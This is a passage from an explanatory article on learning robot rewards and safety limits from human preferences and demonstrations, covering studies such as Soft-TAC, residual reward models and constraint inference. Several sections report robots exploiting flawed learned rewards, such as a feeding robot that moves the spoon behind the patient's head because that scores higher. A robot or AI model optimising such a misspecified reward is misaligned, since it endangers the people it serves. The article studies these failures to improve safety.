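| The game's established reward | 1.00 |

The average success rate of 0.20 came entirely from one of the five practitioners without the coefficient, whose reward had a success rate of 0.992. The other four produced rewards that never led to a landing on the pad. The six practitioners with the coefficient had success rates of 0, 0.17, 0.6, 0.99, 1 and 1.

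Some failures came from weights with the wrong sign. In the group without the coefficient, one practitioner rewarded the lander for crashing and another rewarded it for moving away from the pad. One practitioner with the coefficient also rewarded moving away. All three had success rates of zero.

The better learned reward did significantly better than the practitioners without the coefficient, but not significantly better than those with it. The algorithm had an advantage, since it used all 148 choices while the practitioners watched only 15 of the pairs. But the practitioners worked hard, changing their weights an average of 50 times without the coefficient and 44 times with it. They rated the work as about 30% less demanding when they had the coefficient.

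The coefficient makes the distinction between written and learned rewards less clear. The people who used it chose every weight themselves, but they adjusted the weights to fit someone's comparisons, as a learning algorithm does. Without the coefficient, most of this very small group did badly at writing a reward.

### A better match with worse landings

The established reward, which was written by hand, had the best result in the table: it led to a landing on the pad every time. However, its coefficient, which measures agreement with the expert's choices, was only 0.62. The Soft-TAC rewards had higher coefficients, between 0.81 and 0.88, but led to fewer successful landings.

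One possible reason is that the expert was judging more than whether the lander landed successfully. When both clips ended in failure, the expert preferred a lander that crashed quickly and saved fuel to one that hovered before an inevitable crash. A reward that reproduces this judgement matches the expert's preferences more closely but does not raise the success rate.

A reward for reinforcement learning also has to guide a program through thousands of poor early attempts, and a reward that ranks finished clips correctly may not do that. This matters less for a planner like the Cornell one, which only has to rank complete trajectories as the user would.

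The two learning algorithms used the same comparisons but penalised disagreement with the expert differently. For each comparison, cross-entropy adds ln(1 + e^−d) and Soft-TAC adds 1 − tanh(d), where d is the total reward of the clip the expert preferred minus that of the other clip. If the current weights favour the wrong clip by 5 points, cross-entropy adds about 5, and the comparison still changes the weights almost as strongly as it can. Soft-TAC adds about 2, close to its maximum, and the comparison barely changes the weights.

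Soft-TAC is less sensitive to careless answers because a single answer that contradicts all the others has little effect on the weights. For a safety preference, that could be a disadvantage. Suppose a robot's owner has answered a hundred questions about detours and then objects, once, to a pan passing over a child's head. If the score already strongly favours that route, the objection will change the weights about as little as an accidental answer would. In Lunar Lander, the two algorithms' success rates did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

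### Learned rewards without hand-made features

Muslimani and colleagues also tried rewards that use no hand-made features. A neural network computed the reward from the simulated robot's raw state and action. They tested it on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward, and Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target. Six people had rated clips of Hopper and seven had rated Reacher. Each person gave between 113 and 159 ratings, which the researchers turned into thousands of comparisons.

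| Reward used for training | Final score in Hopper | Final score in Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with cross-entropy | 991 | −30.6 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 1,011 | −23.3 |
| The environment's own reward | 2,540 | −3.5 |

Higher scores are better, so the learned rewards did much worse. In Hopper, robots trained on them scored about 40% as high as a robot trained on the written reward. But the written reward was also used to calculate the score, so the robots trained on it were trained for exactly this test. The score gave no credit for moving in a way the raters liked. The gap shows that the networks failed to recover the written reward, but not that people would have preferred the robots trained on it.

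### Faster and more timid racing

In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues compared learned rewards with the default reward that engineers had written. To teach fast driving, they generated 1,429 comparisons by sorting laps by time, without human judgement. The algorithm learned only the weight for progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised this weight from the default of 1 to about 7, and the average best lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. Cross-entropy lowered it to about 0.5, and laps took slightly longer than with the default. An engineer could have found the improvement by trying a few larger values of this weight.

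In the part of the experiment closest to a safety preference, the car was taught to drive aggressively or timidly from 118 comparisons. According to the main text, these comparisons were based on behaviour such as collisions and leaving the track, while according to the appendix, experts ranked videos without seeing any measurements. The algorithm learned only the weights for overtaking and collisions.

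For timid driving, Soft-TAC removed the reward for overtaking and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to more than 2. The cars then averaged 1.0 collisions per race, compared with 4.4 under the default reward, and finished about one place lower. This shows that an algorithm can turn a ranking of videos into a larger collision penalty without anyone choosing the number. However, the engineers wrote the default reward for racing well rather than for timid driving, so the results don't compare two ways of expressing the same preference.

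The timid rewards fitted their own training data badly. Their coefficient was about −0.27, meaning they disagreed with more of the experts' comparisons than they agreed with. The algorithm could adjust only two weights, so a good fit may not have been possible. The cars still drove timidly. Along with the Lunar Lander results, this suggests that researchers need to check both what a robot does and how well its reward matches people's choices.

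### Adding a learned correction to a written reward

An engineer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a reward that somebody has already written and learn a correction to it:

total reward = written reward + learned correction

A neural network computes the correction from the robot's state, its action and the value of the written reward. The algorithm fits this network to comparisons between short pieces of trajectory. Besides starting rewards written by an engineer, Cao and colleagues tried ones from a language model and ones learned from demonstrations.

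In the kitchen, the written reward could be the score with an egg weight of −0.3. If the owner keeps the eggs in a rigid case, their choices could teach the robot a correction of +0.3 for each waypoint above that case. The straight route's score would then rise from −1.9 to −1.0, above the detour's −1.4, so the robot would go straight. Above an open carton the correction would stay at zero, and the robot would still take the detour.

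Cao and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated tasks such as pressing a button and opening a door. In two of these tasks, robots trained on the starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while robots trained on the starting reward plus a learned correction reached 100%. In the button task, a robot whose starting reward came from demonstrations also reached 100% when the algorithm kept that reward and learned a correction, but got stuck at 20% when the algorithm changed the reward directly.

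The written starting reward made the robot less dependent on accurate feedback. When 10% of the comparisons in the button task had the wrong answer, the success rate was 98.8% with the written reward and 16.0% for a method that learned only from comparisons. With 15% wrong answers, the rates fell to 46.0% and 2.3%.

The method also worked on a real Franka arm after training in simulation. The hardest task was to pick up a block and move it to a target. The written reward measured only the distance between the gripper and the block, but it helped the robot start learning. After 800,000 training steps, the arm succeeded in 95% of attempts with the combined reward and in none with comparisons alone. In an easier task, pushing the block, it succeeded in 95% of attempts with the combined reward and 90% with comparisons alone.

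In most of these experiments, including those on the Franka arm, a program answered the comparisons using the true reward. In one simulated task, opening a window, five volunteers answered 400 questions in total, and learning was again faster with the combined reward than with comparisons alone. The screen showed the volunteers a total reward for each clip as a rough guide, so they weren't relying only on their own judgement. None of the tasks involved a safety preference.

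A learned correction can also cancel a written rule. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a written reward, so that it favoured the opposite of what the task required. The robot still reached 100% success because the learned correction compensated. This helps when the engineer has made a mistake, but a run of bad feedback could cancel a sound safety rule in the same way.

The correction lies between −1 and 1 at each step, but it adds up along a route. Over ten steps, it can add 10 to one route and subtract 10 from another, and this difference of 20 is enough to outweigh a written penalty of 15 for carrying a pan over someone's head.

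## How learned preferences go wrong

A learned score can fit every correction a person has made and still be wrong about the next object, and a single correction is enough to cause this.

### Blaming the wrong property

Suppose the cast-iron pan has just come off the stove, so its labels are "heavy" and "hot". The robot proposes to carry it straight across the open carton of eggs, with three waypoints above them, and the owner supplies a path around them. The owner is worried about the pan's weight. But the perceptron adds the difference between the two trajectories' features to every weight that applies, and here two apply:

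- Heavy load above a fragile object: 0 + (0 − 3) = −3
- Hot load above a fragile object: 0 + (0 − 3) = −3

Later the robot has to carry a hot but light bread roll across the table. A route with two waypoints above the eggs scores 2 × (−3) = −6 and a route around them scores 0, so the robot takes the detour, even though nobody ever objected to it carrying a bread roll over eggs.

More corrections with hot pans won't help. When the load is both heavy and hot, the score depends only on the sum of the two weights, so −6 and 0 would fit the owner's corrections as well as −3 and −3. The same is true when the Bradley-Terry model is used to fit the weights to comparisons. Cold pans don't help the perceptron either, because the robot already carries them around the eggs, so the owner accepts the route and the weights stay the same.

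The owner could correct the bread roll's detour by supplying the direct route, which has two waypoints above the eggs. That would raise the "hot" weight from −3 to −1, and the robot would still take the detour next time. A second correction would raise the weight to +1. On this weight alone, every waypoint with a hot roll above the eggs would then add to the robot's score, so the robot would have a reason to linger there.

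A better remedy is to ask about a case that separates the two properties. Asked about the roll, the owner will pick the direct route if weight was the problem and the detour if heat was. A question about another hot pan would not separate them, because both explanations predict the same answer. A program that selects questions by mutual information would choose the one about the roll, provided it can change the load as well as the route.

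Researchers call it causal confusion when a program relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens while a program is learning a reward. The paper also describes a related mistake in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so programs could confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

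Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how serious the effect can be in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural networks to predict rewards for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task. A program answered the comparisons using each task's true reward, so the answers contained no human error. They then trained robots on the learned rewards.

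| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of robots trained on the learned reward | Success of robots trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance is zero at the mouth and negative behind it, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Under the learned reward, this robot scored an average total of 277, while robots that had trained on the true reward and fed the patient properly scored only 124. The fault was therefore in the learned reward, and training the robot better on it would have made things worse.

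In the reaching task, fast joint movements happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the network's inputs, since the true reward didn't depend on them. The same remedy didn't fix the feeding task, because the reward there depends on where the spoon is relative to the mouth. Similarly, deleting the label "hot" in the kitchen example would lift the restriction on the bread roll, but the robot could then no longer learn to keep hot coffee away from people.

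They also tried penalising robots for straying from the situations in the training data, which made performance even worse. They suggest asking new questions as the robot learns, but explored this only briefly.

A planner that picks from a list of sampled trajectories has fewer chances to find an absurd motion with a high score than a robot that practises for a million steps. The risk grows with a longer list or a more powerful search. In either case, even if a learned reward ranks new examples well, the robot can still choose a bad motion, because its search for high scores will lead it to motions unlike any of the examples.

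### Features that the teacher neglected

If someone demonstrating how to carry a full coffee cup moves it past a laptop at a different distance each time, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close it gets to the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright.

In the model used by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the probability that a person demonstrates a trajectory τ is

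P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here wᵢ is the person's true weight on feature i, and βᵢ measures how consistently the demonstrations follow that weight. The probability depends only on their product, so if βᵢ is zero, any value of wᵢ explains the demonstrations equally well. Standard methods use a single β for all features, so they assign a low weight to any feature the demonstrations neglect, even if the person cares about it.

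Their remedy starts by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 29, 30 and 31 centimetres in three demonstrations, and passes a person at 20, 50 and 80 centimetres. The variances are 1 and 900, which suggests that the teacher was controlling the first distance and not the second. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the program compares each variance with those of simulated teachers who did or didn't care about that feature. The robot then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

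This test fails when the scene itself keeps a feature constant, as when the eggs sit in a corner that no sensible route crosses.

Merker and colleagues tested the second half of the method, in which the robot asks for more demonstrations, with 12 people who guided a real Franka arm by hand. They told everyone all four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the motion it currently rated best, or named the neglected feature.

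The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature. The gain was about 2% of the range between the best and worst test trajectories, while the reward got slightly worse in the other two conditions. Much of the gain came from how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations rather than from better teaching. When the robot had named a feature, the algorithm relied on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest. Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

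However, that weighting is justified only if the robot has information about what the person was paying attention to. People who had only watched the robot move often misidentified the neglected feature, so naming the feature is useful even if it barely changes how people move the arm.

Later in 2026, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with the targeted comparisons of *Asking Smarter Questions*. In simulation, the advantage over standard questions fell from 13.0% after five answers to 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four answers, when the robot carried a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. In that case, the simulated teacher had neglected both the robot's distance from the person and whether the utensil's point faced them.

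In the user study of these comparisons, naming the neglected feature helped about as much as changing the robot's starting assumptions about the weights. It also made the questions easier to answer and lowered participants' workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants didn't significantly prefer it. A simulated teacher, not the participants, gave the faulty demonstrations. It ignored one feature completely, whereas a real teacher's attention would probably vary.

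The group then tried the method in a kitchen where a robot arm carries a knife past a stove and a cat. The program learned from ten simulated answers, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring trajectories. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to the cat than the new one did. But the stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so even with better questions, the gripper could pass close to the edge of the stove and still get a good score.

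If the program wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it throws away good information, and the robot has a worse reward until new answers replace that information.

### Features that the robot does not have

No weight can express a difference that the robot doesn't measure. The rigid plastic egg case shows how two reasonable corrections can then cancel each other. On Monday, the owner teaches the robot to carry a cold pan around an open carton, and the weight for a heavy load above a fragile object becomes −3. On Tuesday, the eggs are in the rigid case. The robot takes the detour again, and the owner supplies the direct route, with three waypoints above the case. The weight becomes

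−3 + (3 − 0) = 0

On Wednesday, the eggs are back in an open carton. This weight no longer reflects Monday's correction, so the robot may carry the pan straight over them. Both corrections were right, but the second undid the first because the robot labels both containers "fragile".

A feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues shows the same problem in a neural network. When the network's inputs included the state of the food, robots trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. Without that information, they succeeded in 4.0%, because they brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. Robots trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts even though they couldn't observe the food either, so the missing information mattered more for learning the reward than for carrying out the task.

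A network may fail to learn a preference even when it has all the raw measurements it needs. In an itch-scratching task, a proper scratch required the tool to touch the right place, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact and keep its force below a limit. The network had the data for all three conditions but failed to combine them, even with more comparisons. Performance improved dramatically once the researchers added a hand-written feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

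Some newer methods try to learn such concepts from people. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) noticed that people who customise a robot already reveal what matters to them when they browse. In their study, 25 participants designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot that helped them find things in a room. They could search thousands of videos, sounds and head movements and try out any that interested them.

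The algorithm divides each page of results into the behaviours that a person tried and the ones they ignored. It then takes two behaviours from one group, A and P, and one from the other, N, and trains a network to reduce

max[d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0]

where d is the squared distance between two behaviours in the network's list of features and α is a chosen margin. The penalty reaches zero when A is closer to P than to N by at least that margin. Over many examples, the network's features come to reflect the differences that guided people's choices. In a second study with 42 other people, these features captured preferences better than features that a network had learned from the behaviours alone, and they needed fewer answers from each person.

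This approach removes the need to name features in advance, but the evidence for it concerns users' tastes rather than safety. Dennler and colleagues assume that every behaviour offered to users completes the task without errors. Ignoring a behaviour is also weak evidence that it is dangerous, because someone browsing ways to carry a pan might skip a route because it looks slow or because it passes over a child. The network also can't learn about anything missing from the recordings, such as eggs inside a closed box.

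Another approach is to let people say what they are judging. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators watch two trajectories, name their own criteria, such as speed, safety or carefulness, and pick the better trajectory on each. A single neural network learns from all these answers. It takes in the camera images and the words of the criterion and outputs a score for that criterion. Because its input includes the words, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same criterion.

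The robot then learns to act from recorded trajectories and their scores on a list of criteria. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores on every criterion. Across four real tasks and two simulated ones, this method improved performance by 38 percentage points over methods that used only success labels or a single overall preference. The real tasks included setting a table, where carefulness was one of the criteria.

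Separate criteria also help the program identify the right reason for a preference. If an annotator says that one trajectory is slower but safer for the eggs, the program doesn't have to guess why they preferred it. The annotator could even name "heavy things over eggs" as a criterion, so this method comes close to letting people write their own features in plain words. But someone has to notice the danger first, and the cameras have to show it. The user also still has to choose weights, in effect, when deciding how much speed and how much care to request.

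### Too few examples of bad behaviour

A program learns to penalise something only if its training data includes examples with and without it. Suppose every trajectory in the data keeps the pan away from people's heads. The feature for passing over a head is then zero in every trajectory, so it is also zero in every difference between two trajectories. Its weight stays at its starting value of zero, however many comparisons people make, and the robot applies no penalty for carrying a pan over someone's head.

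Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is now a general problem for reward models that watch videos of robots. They tested three of them:

- ReWind learns mainly from successful demonstrations. Its target score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the length of the video. Its only examples of failure are artificial ones, made by altering successful videos.
- GVL asks GPT-5, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, to judge the robot's progress.
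- Dopamine is a similar type of model with extra training to predict progress.

The researchers compared these models with human ratings of real robot videos from RoboArena, a benchmark that several laboratories run on their own robots. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. On tasks that required tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, this fell to between 52% and 62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

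These percentages include all disagreements, even those where a model's score was too low. The evidence that scores were too high comes from particular videos. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside a plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores. The lid was getting closer to the table and the nuts were leaving the cup, and both usually happen when the task is going well.

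Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions of what could go wrong made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks. On harder tasks, the examples also had to include a low score at the moment of failure, and accuracy then rose by about 10%. This supports their case, but the examples came from the same tasks on which they tested the model. The result doesn't show that failure videos from one task, such as dropping a whiteboard wiper, would help a robot with a different one, such as judging a pan above some eggs.

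Failure data are scarce because collecting them on a real robot takes time and may break something or hurt someone. Most datasets are also made to train robots by imitation, so their makers discard the failures. Tian and colleagues ask laboratories and companies to keep and publish data from failures that already happen, which would take little extra effort and require no deliberate accidents.

They also consider the objection that robots lack information people would have, such as touch and sound. They reply that people judged the same videos accurately without it. Another objection is that a robot could estimate how uncertain it is and act cautiously when in doubt. They answer that nobody can measure how often a reward model wrongly approves bad behaviour from examples of good behaviour alone. This is a convincing point about measurement, but a cautious robot might still avoid many accidents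 without knowing its exact error rate.

Simulated comparisons like those of Merker and colleagues can show bad motions safely. They work particularly well for the rule about carrying heavy objects over fragile ones, because a person can object to the route without seeing anything fall. A rule about what to set on top of what is harder to teach this way, because the simulator would have to show correctly how much weight a cake or a carton can bear. Otherwise, the person would be judging the wrong outcome.

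### Rare hazards

Every problem so far gets worse when the danger is uncommon. Suppose a child reaches across the table in one task out of 500. A family that supervises its robot for 50 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing this even once. Even then, the family can correct the robot only if it proposes a bad motion at that moment.

Ordinary tests won't reveal the gap either. If one test comparison in 500 involves a child, a reward that gets all of those wrong and the rest right is still 99.8% accurate.

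Asking good questions helps only if the program has suitable trajectories to ask about. In the kitchen with the knife, few of the available trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so comparisons that would teach the robot to balance the two were rare, even though both hazards were present in every scene. A simulator can create more such cases, but a person or another program first has to think of including a hazard such as the child.

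Filters that reduce the user's effort can also remove rare hazards. Both of Merker and colleagues' methods use a language model to discard irrelevant features, with instructions to keep a feature only if ignoring it would "commonly" lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it when in doubt. This rule is sensible for a fork near a coffee cup, but it could discard a danger that causes serious harm once in a thousand trips, and the robot would then have little reason to ask about it. It would be better to keep doubtful safety features, even if the robot then asks a few extra questions.

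### Whose judgement the robot learns

The people who teach a robot may also disagree with each other. Jain and colleagues called the differences between the grocery users in the Cornell study marginal, but the individual ratings are less clear on this point.

| User | Rating of own results | Rating of others' results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.6 | +0.7 |
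| 3 | 4.4 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | +0.2 |

The reported average difference of 0.6 is based on absolute values. With the signs included, people rated their own results only 0.24 points higher on average. But User 3 preferred their own results by more than a point, and User 4 preferred the other students' results.

These ratings reflect both what users wanted and how well they taught it. User 4 may have wanted the same things as everyone else but been worse at teaching them. User 3 may have had unusual preferences, or may just have been proud of the result. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show everyone the same trajectories and compare their choices.

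Disagreement matters most when one robot learns from several people. Suppose three people share the kitchen. Two don't mind if the pan goes straight over the eggs, but the third, who owns the eggs, wants it to go around. All three answer the same question, and an algorithm uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit one egg weight to their answers. The model treats the owner's objection as an occasional mistake. If β is 10 and the weight on length stays at −1, the best fit is an egg weight of −0.11. The robot goes around the eggs only if the weight is more negative than −0.13, so it takes the straight route every time.

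The obvious remedy is a separate score for each person. This works well for preferences like those Dennler and colleagues describe, where one user wants the robot to bark when it finds a lost item and another prefers a chime. Freeform criteria could also help, since one person can ask the same robot for more care than another does, without retraining it. The two people would still have to agree on which of two motions is more careful. Jain and colleagues suggest that future work could extend their method to satisfy a whole population of users whose preferences differ significantly.

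Separate scores don't determine what the robot should do when the person giving the order isn't the one at risk. The cook may be happy with a quick route that takes a knife past a guest's shoulder. But the guest has never corrected the robot, so its learned scores don't reflect how close the guest would let the knife come.

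## Preferences that can be traded away and limits that cannot

When a robot carries a knife near a guest, it needs a limit that protects the guest no matter how much of a hurry the cook is in. A learned score that adds up weighted preferences doesn't provide that limit, because a large enough gain in speed can offset a loss in safety.

Suppose a robot carrying a heavy pan has a weight of −3 for each waypoint at which a heavy load is above a fragile object, and a weight of −1 for each 10 centimetres of detour. The direct route has two waypoints above an open carton of eggs and scores −6. The only other route is 70 centimetres longer and scores −7, so the robot carries the pan over the eggs. Doubling the first weight to −6 lowers the direct route's score to −12, and the robot takes the detour. But it would still go over the eggs if the detour were longer than 1.2 metres, and a larger weight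 would only increase that distance.

A weight of −100 would keep the robot from passing over the eggs if the only drawback of avoiding them were a longer path, since no kitchen has a 20-metre detour. But raising one weight makes all the others count for less by comparison. Suppose the robot also has a weight of −50 for each waypoint within 30 centimetres of a person. A path with two waypoints above the eggs loses 200 points, while a path with three waypoints close to the guest loses 150, so the robot would choose the second path.

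### Which preferences should be limits

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses the example of a self-driving car, which must avoid collisions altogether, so merely penalizing them is not enough. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) applies the same reasoning to a robot arm that must not spill coffee, wherever the cup starts and wherever it has to go.

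The coffee is a less convincing case for a hard limit than the car. A hard limit makes sense when almost no one would break it for any amount of convenience. Keeping a knife away from people meets that standard, because the injury could be permanent and the person at risk may gain nothing from the shorter route. Protecting eggs doesn't justify a hard limit, because a carton costs a few dollars and most owners would rather lose it than let dinner burn while the robot looks for another way round.

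The robot must also be able to measure whatever the limit refers to. It can estimate the distance between a knife and the nearest person, but "fragile" has no agreed threshold. A hard limit based on a poor measurement will sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily or fail to stop it when it should.

Sometimes no route satisfies even a well-chosen limit, so an engineer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case. Standing still is often safe, but not if the arm is holding a pan of boiling water above the guest's hand. The engineer can rank the limits, so that the robot gives up a ban on crossing the eggs before it reduces the distance it must keep from people. The engineer can also have the robot ask what to do, which works only if somebody is there to answer.

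### Inferring a limit from what people avoid

People may keep to a limit without stating it. Suppose the robot knows that the owner likes short routes, and sees the owner carry the pan 1.4 metres around the eggs when the straight route is 1.0 metre. If the owner could have taken the straight route, something on it must be off limits.

Chou and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. It takes the demonstrator's cost function, such as path length, as known, and then works in three steps:

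1. It samples trajectories that have the same start and goal as the demonstration, that the robot could physically carry out, and that cost less.
2. It divides the space into cells and gives each cell a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it isn't.
3. It searches for values that explain both the demonstrations and the cheaper trajectories that nobody took.

The search has to satisfy two conditions:

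Σ O(z) = 0 along every demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 along every cheaper trajectory

The first condition means the demonstrator never entered a forbidden cell. The second means every trajectory that scores better than the demonstrator's passes through at least one forbidden cell. To find which cells must be forbidden, the program marks each one safe in turn and checks whether any solution remains.

A whole trajectory gives only vague information, since any of its cells could be the forbidden one. The program therefore also samples trajectories that differ from the demonstration at a single waypoint. If such a trajectory scores better on the task objective than the demonstration, the new waypoint must be in a forbidden cell.

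Chou and colleagues illustrated the method on a grid of 25 cells, which allows 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations left eight cells unvisited, which reduced the possible sets to 256. Adding the lower-cost trajectories reduced them to three. At least one of two cells had to be forbidden, but no further demonstration could have shown whether it was one, the other or both, because every lower-cost trajectory through one of them also passed through another cell that might have been forbidden.

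People rarely take the best possible route, so a trajectory with a slightly lower cost than theirs may be acceptable. For people's demonstrations in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated trajectories with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly forbidden. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of being forbidden fell from one to zero. The resulting map of the forbidden area was the least accurate in their experiments.

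### Forbidden or merely unattractive

When every demonstration is safe, a place that nobody visited may be forbidden or just out of the way. For example, the owner never carries the pan behind the laptop, but that route is longer than the one the owner takes, so the demonstrations don't show whether the owner would mind it.

The method also can't prove that places deep inside a forbidden area are forbidden. If waypoints are at most 10 centimetres apart, it can do so only for places within 10 centimetres of the area's edge. A trajectory that goes deeper passes through several forbidden places, and the method can't determine which of them led the demonstrator to avoid that trajectory.

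A more basic ambiguity is whether there is a limit at all. The owner's 40-centimetre detour is equally consistent with an absolute ban on crossing the eggs and with any penalty for crossing them that outweighs 40 centimetres of extra travel. More detours of the same length would not distinguish the two explanations, but a single trip over the eggs to avoid a very long detour would rule out the ban. Chou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that they already know the cost function and that whatever it fails to explain is a limit. That assumption already settles whether the owner's rule about eggs is a preference or a limit, which is what the robot is supposed to find out.

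Later work relaxes the assumption. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) searches for a cost function and a limit that together explain the demonstrations. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DEMONSTRATE*, find this joint estimation "difficult and often ambiguous" and collect two sets of demonstrations instead. The robot first learns the costs from demonstrations in which the forbidden region doesn't affect the best path. It then uses those costs to infer the limit from demonstrations in which the region does affect the path. The owner of the eggs could do the same by first carrying the pan across an empty table. This still wouldn't reveal whether the owner would cross the eggs to avoid a very long detour, unless one of the demonstrations offered that choice.

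### Methods from 2025 and 2026

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to choose what people demonstrate. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, have the robot pick the start and goal. Their method treats an efficient path around a forbidden area like a string pulled tight around a post, which touches the post where it bends. In mathematical terms, the path satisfies

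∇c + λ∇g = 0

where c is the cost, g is a function that reaches zero at the edge of the forbidden area, and λ is how hard the edge pushes back. If the path isn't touching the edge, λ is zero. (The full version has further terms for the limits that the robot already knows.) The program keeps an estimate of where the edge lies and how uncertain each part of it is. It then requests a start and goal whose shortest permitted path should press against an uncertain part.

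In simulations of a wheeled robot with three differently shaped forbidden areas, this method classified between 99.6% and 100% of test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when the program chose starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. The differences look small because most points are easy to classify, but the mistakes cluster near the edges, where a robot that takes efficient paths will spend much of its time. Qiu and colleagues also report better results on a seven-joint arm, in simulation and in hardware, but give no percentages. A program generated the demonstrations by minimising the same path cost that the learner assumed, so the tests don't show how well the method works with human demonstrations.

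Other researchers train a neural network to recognise forbidden situations, which usually requires examples of robots breaking the limit. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead generates those examples using a model of how the robot moves, learned from safe demonstrations. The method makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward, the method labels it as forbidden, on the assumption that the demonstrator avoided it because it would have broken the limit.

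This inference is provably correct if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact. Even then, only one moment in the changed version has to be forbidden, but training raises the average estimate of danger over all of it, so the estimate also rises for some harmless moments.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71. The best competing method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.43 even though it had extra data that could include violations. When a planner used the learned maps, the robot spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. With the true map, the figure still reached 6% in one maze, because the robot cut corners while following its route.

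The task was easier when a person supplied the form of the limit and the program had to find only one number. For a simulated running robot that had to stay in front of a line at −3, the program put the line at −2.98 after one demonstration. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, it put the line at −2.05, which was stricter than necessary. ICSDICE put it at −3.99 for the four-legged robot, which would have let the robot go almost one unit too far.

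Another approach trains the robot to stay close to what people demonstrated, without a map of forbidden places. Papadopoulos and Vouros have published two such methods. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) presents the first, and describes the robot as satisfying the demonstrated limits only "softly". *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents the second, SafeQIL, which uses a classifier to estimate how closely the robot's situation resembles the demonstrations. When the situation looks unfamiliar, training adds a penalty and discourages the robot from predicting more reward than a comparable demonstrated step would bring.

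The tests of SafeQIL used four simulated tasks, each with 40 demonstrations from people using a keyboard. The cost in the table measures how much a robot broke the task's hidden limits.

| Task | Cost, ordinary reinforcement learning | Cost, SafeQIL | Task reward, SafeQIL | Task reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating past obstacles to a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Staying within a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
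| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93%, but the human demonstrators had a cost of zero in every task. On two tasks, the robot also did so little of its job that its reward was negative. A rival method that learns an explicit limit did better at staying within the boundary, with a cost of 5.5, but its cost on the navigation task was 63.0, higher than with no safety training.

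Even if a planner enforces a learned constraint without exception, the robot can still cross the real limit, because the learned constraint is an estimate and may be wrong.

### How a safety filter works

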